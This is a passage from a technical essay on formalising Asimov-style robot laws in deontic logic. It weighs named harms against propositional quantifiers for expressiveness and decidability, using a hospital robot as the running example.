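The 2006 paper treats the tension between expressiveness and efficiency as one of three threats to its programme. That threat is now much smaller for questions designers can settle before a robot starts work, such as whether a code can ever produce contradictory duties. But people have to decide what "injurious" covers before they can prove anything useful about a code of ethics, and the example of the wound and the light shows that a plausible definition can make a good law contradictory.

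Questions that come up during work, however, need quick answers. If a doctor orders R1 to move a patient, R1 has to establish within seconds that no injury would follow. If the search for a proof runs out of time, the failure does not show whether the order is harmful or the proof is merely hard to find. R1 would then have to suspend its behaviour and call the overseers, as Bringsjord and colleagues propose. If this happened often, the robot would be of little use, so a list of harms and a fast, decidable logic are still attractive for decisions on the ward.

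### What would settle the question

The Second Law needs "some harm" inside its exception, so a code without any quantifier of this kind has to list the harms. But the quantifier does not have to range over every state of affairs. The order itself can be arbitrary, since people can order robots to do almost anything, but "for every order" is at the front of the law and can be a schema. Only the harms need a variable inside the formula. If h ranges over harms as objects, and Occurs(h) means that h happens, the Second Law becomes the following, for every sentence φ:

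∀x∀y((Robot(x) ∧ Human(y) ∧ Orders(y, x, φ) ∧ ¬∃h∃z(Human(z) ∧ Injurious(h, z) ∧ □([x] φ → Occurs(h)) ∧ ◇¬Occurs(h))) → ⊙x φ)

This version has only first-order variables, but MADL still cannot express it, so Bringsjord and colleagues were right that the laws as a whole need a richer logic. For a fixed number of agents, though, this version should translate into ordinary first-order logic, where every valid conclusion has a proof. With full quantification over states of affairs, that guarantee fails as soon as two agents share a ward.

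Whether named harms are enough is partly an empirical question. Someone could write a realistic hospital code twice, once with harms as objects and once in LogiKEY with variables ranging over all states of affairs, and compare the verdicts on a large set of cases. If the verdicts differed only for combinations like the two drugs, and adding a few names removed the differences, propositional quantifiers would be a convenience. If new cases kept arising that no named harm covered, the quantifiers would be necessary. No such comparison seems to exist.

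It is also unknown whether codes with quantifiers only in their exceptions stay decidable for two or more agents. A proof that they do would remove most of the objection to propositional quantifiers, while a proof that even these codes are as hard as second-order logic would be a strong reason to use named harms, at least for a robot that has to work out its own duties on the ward.
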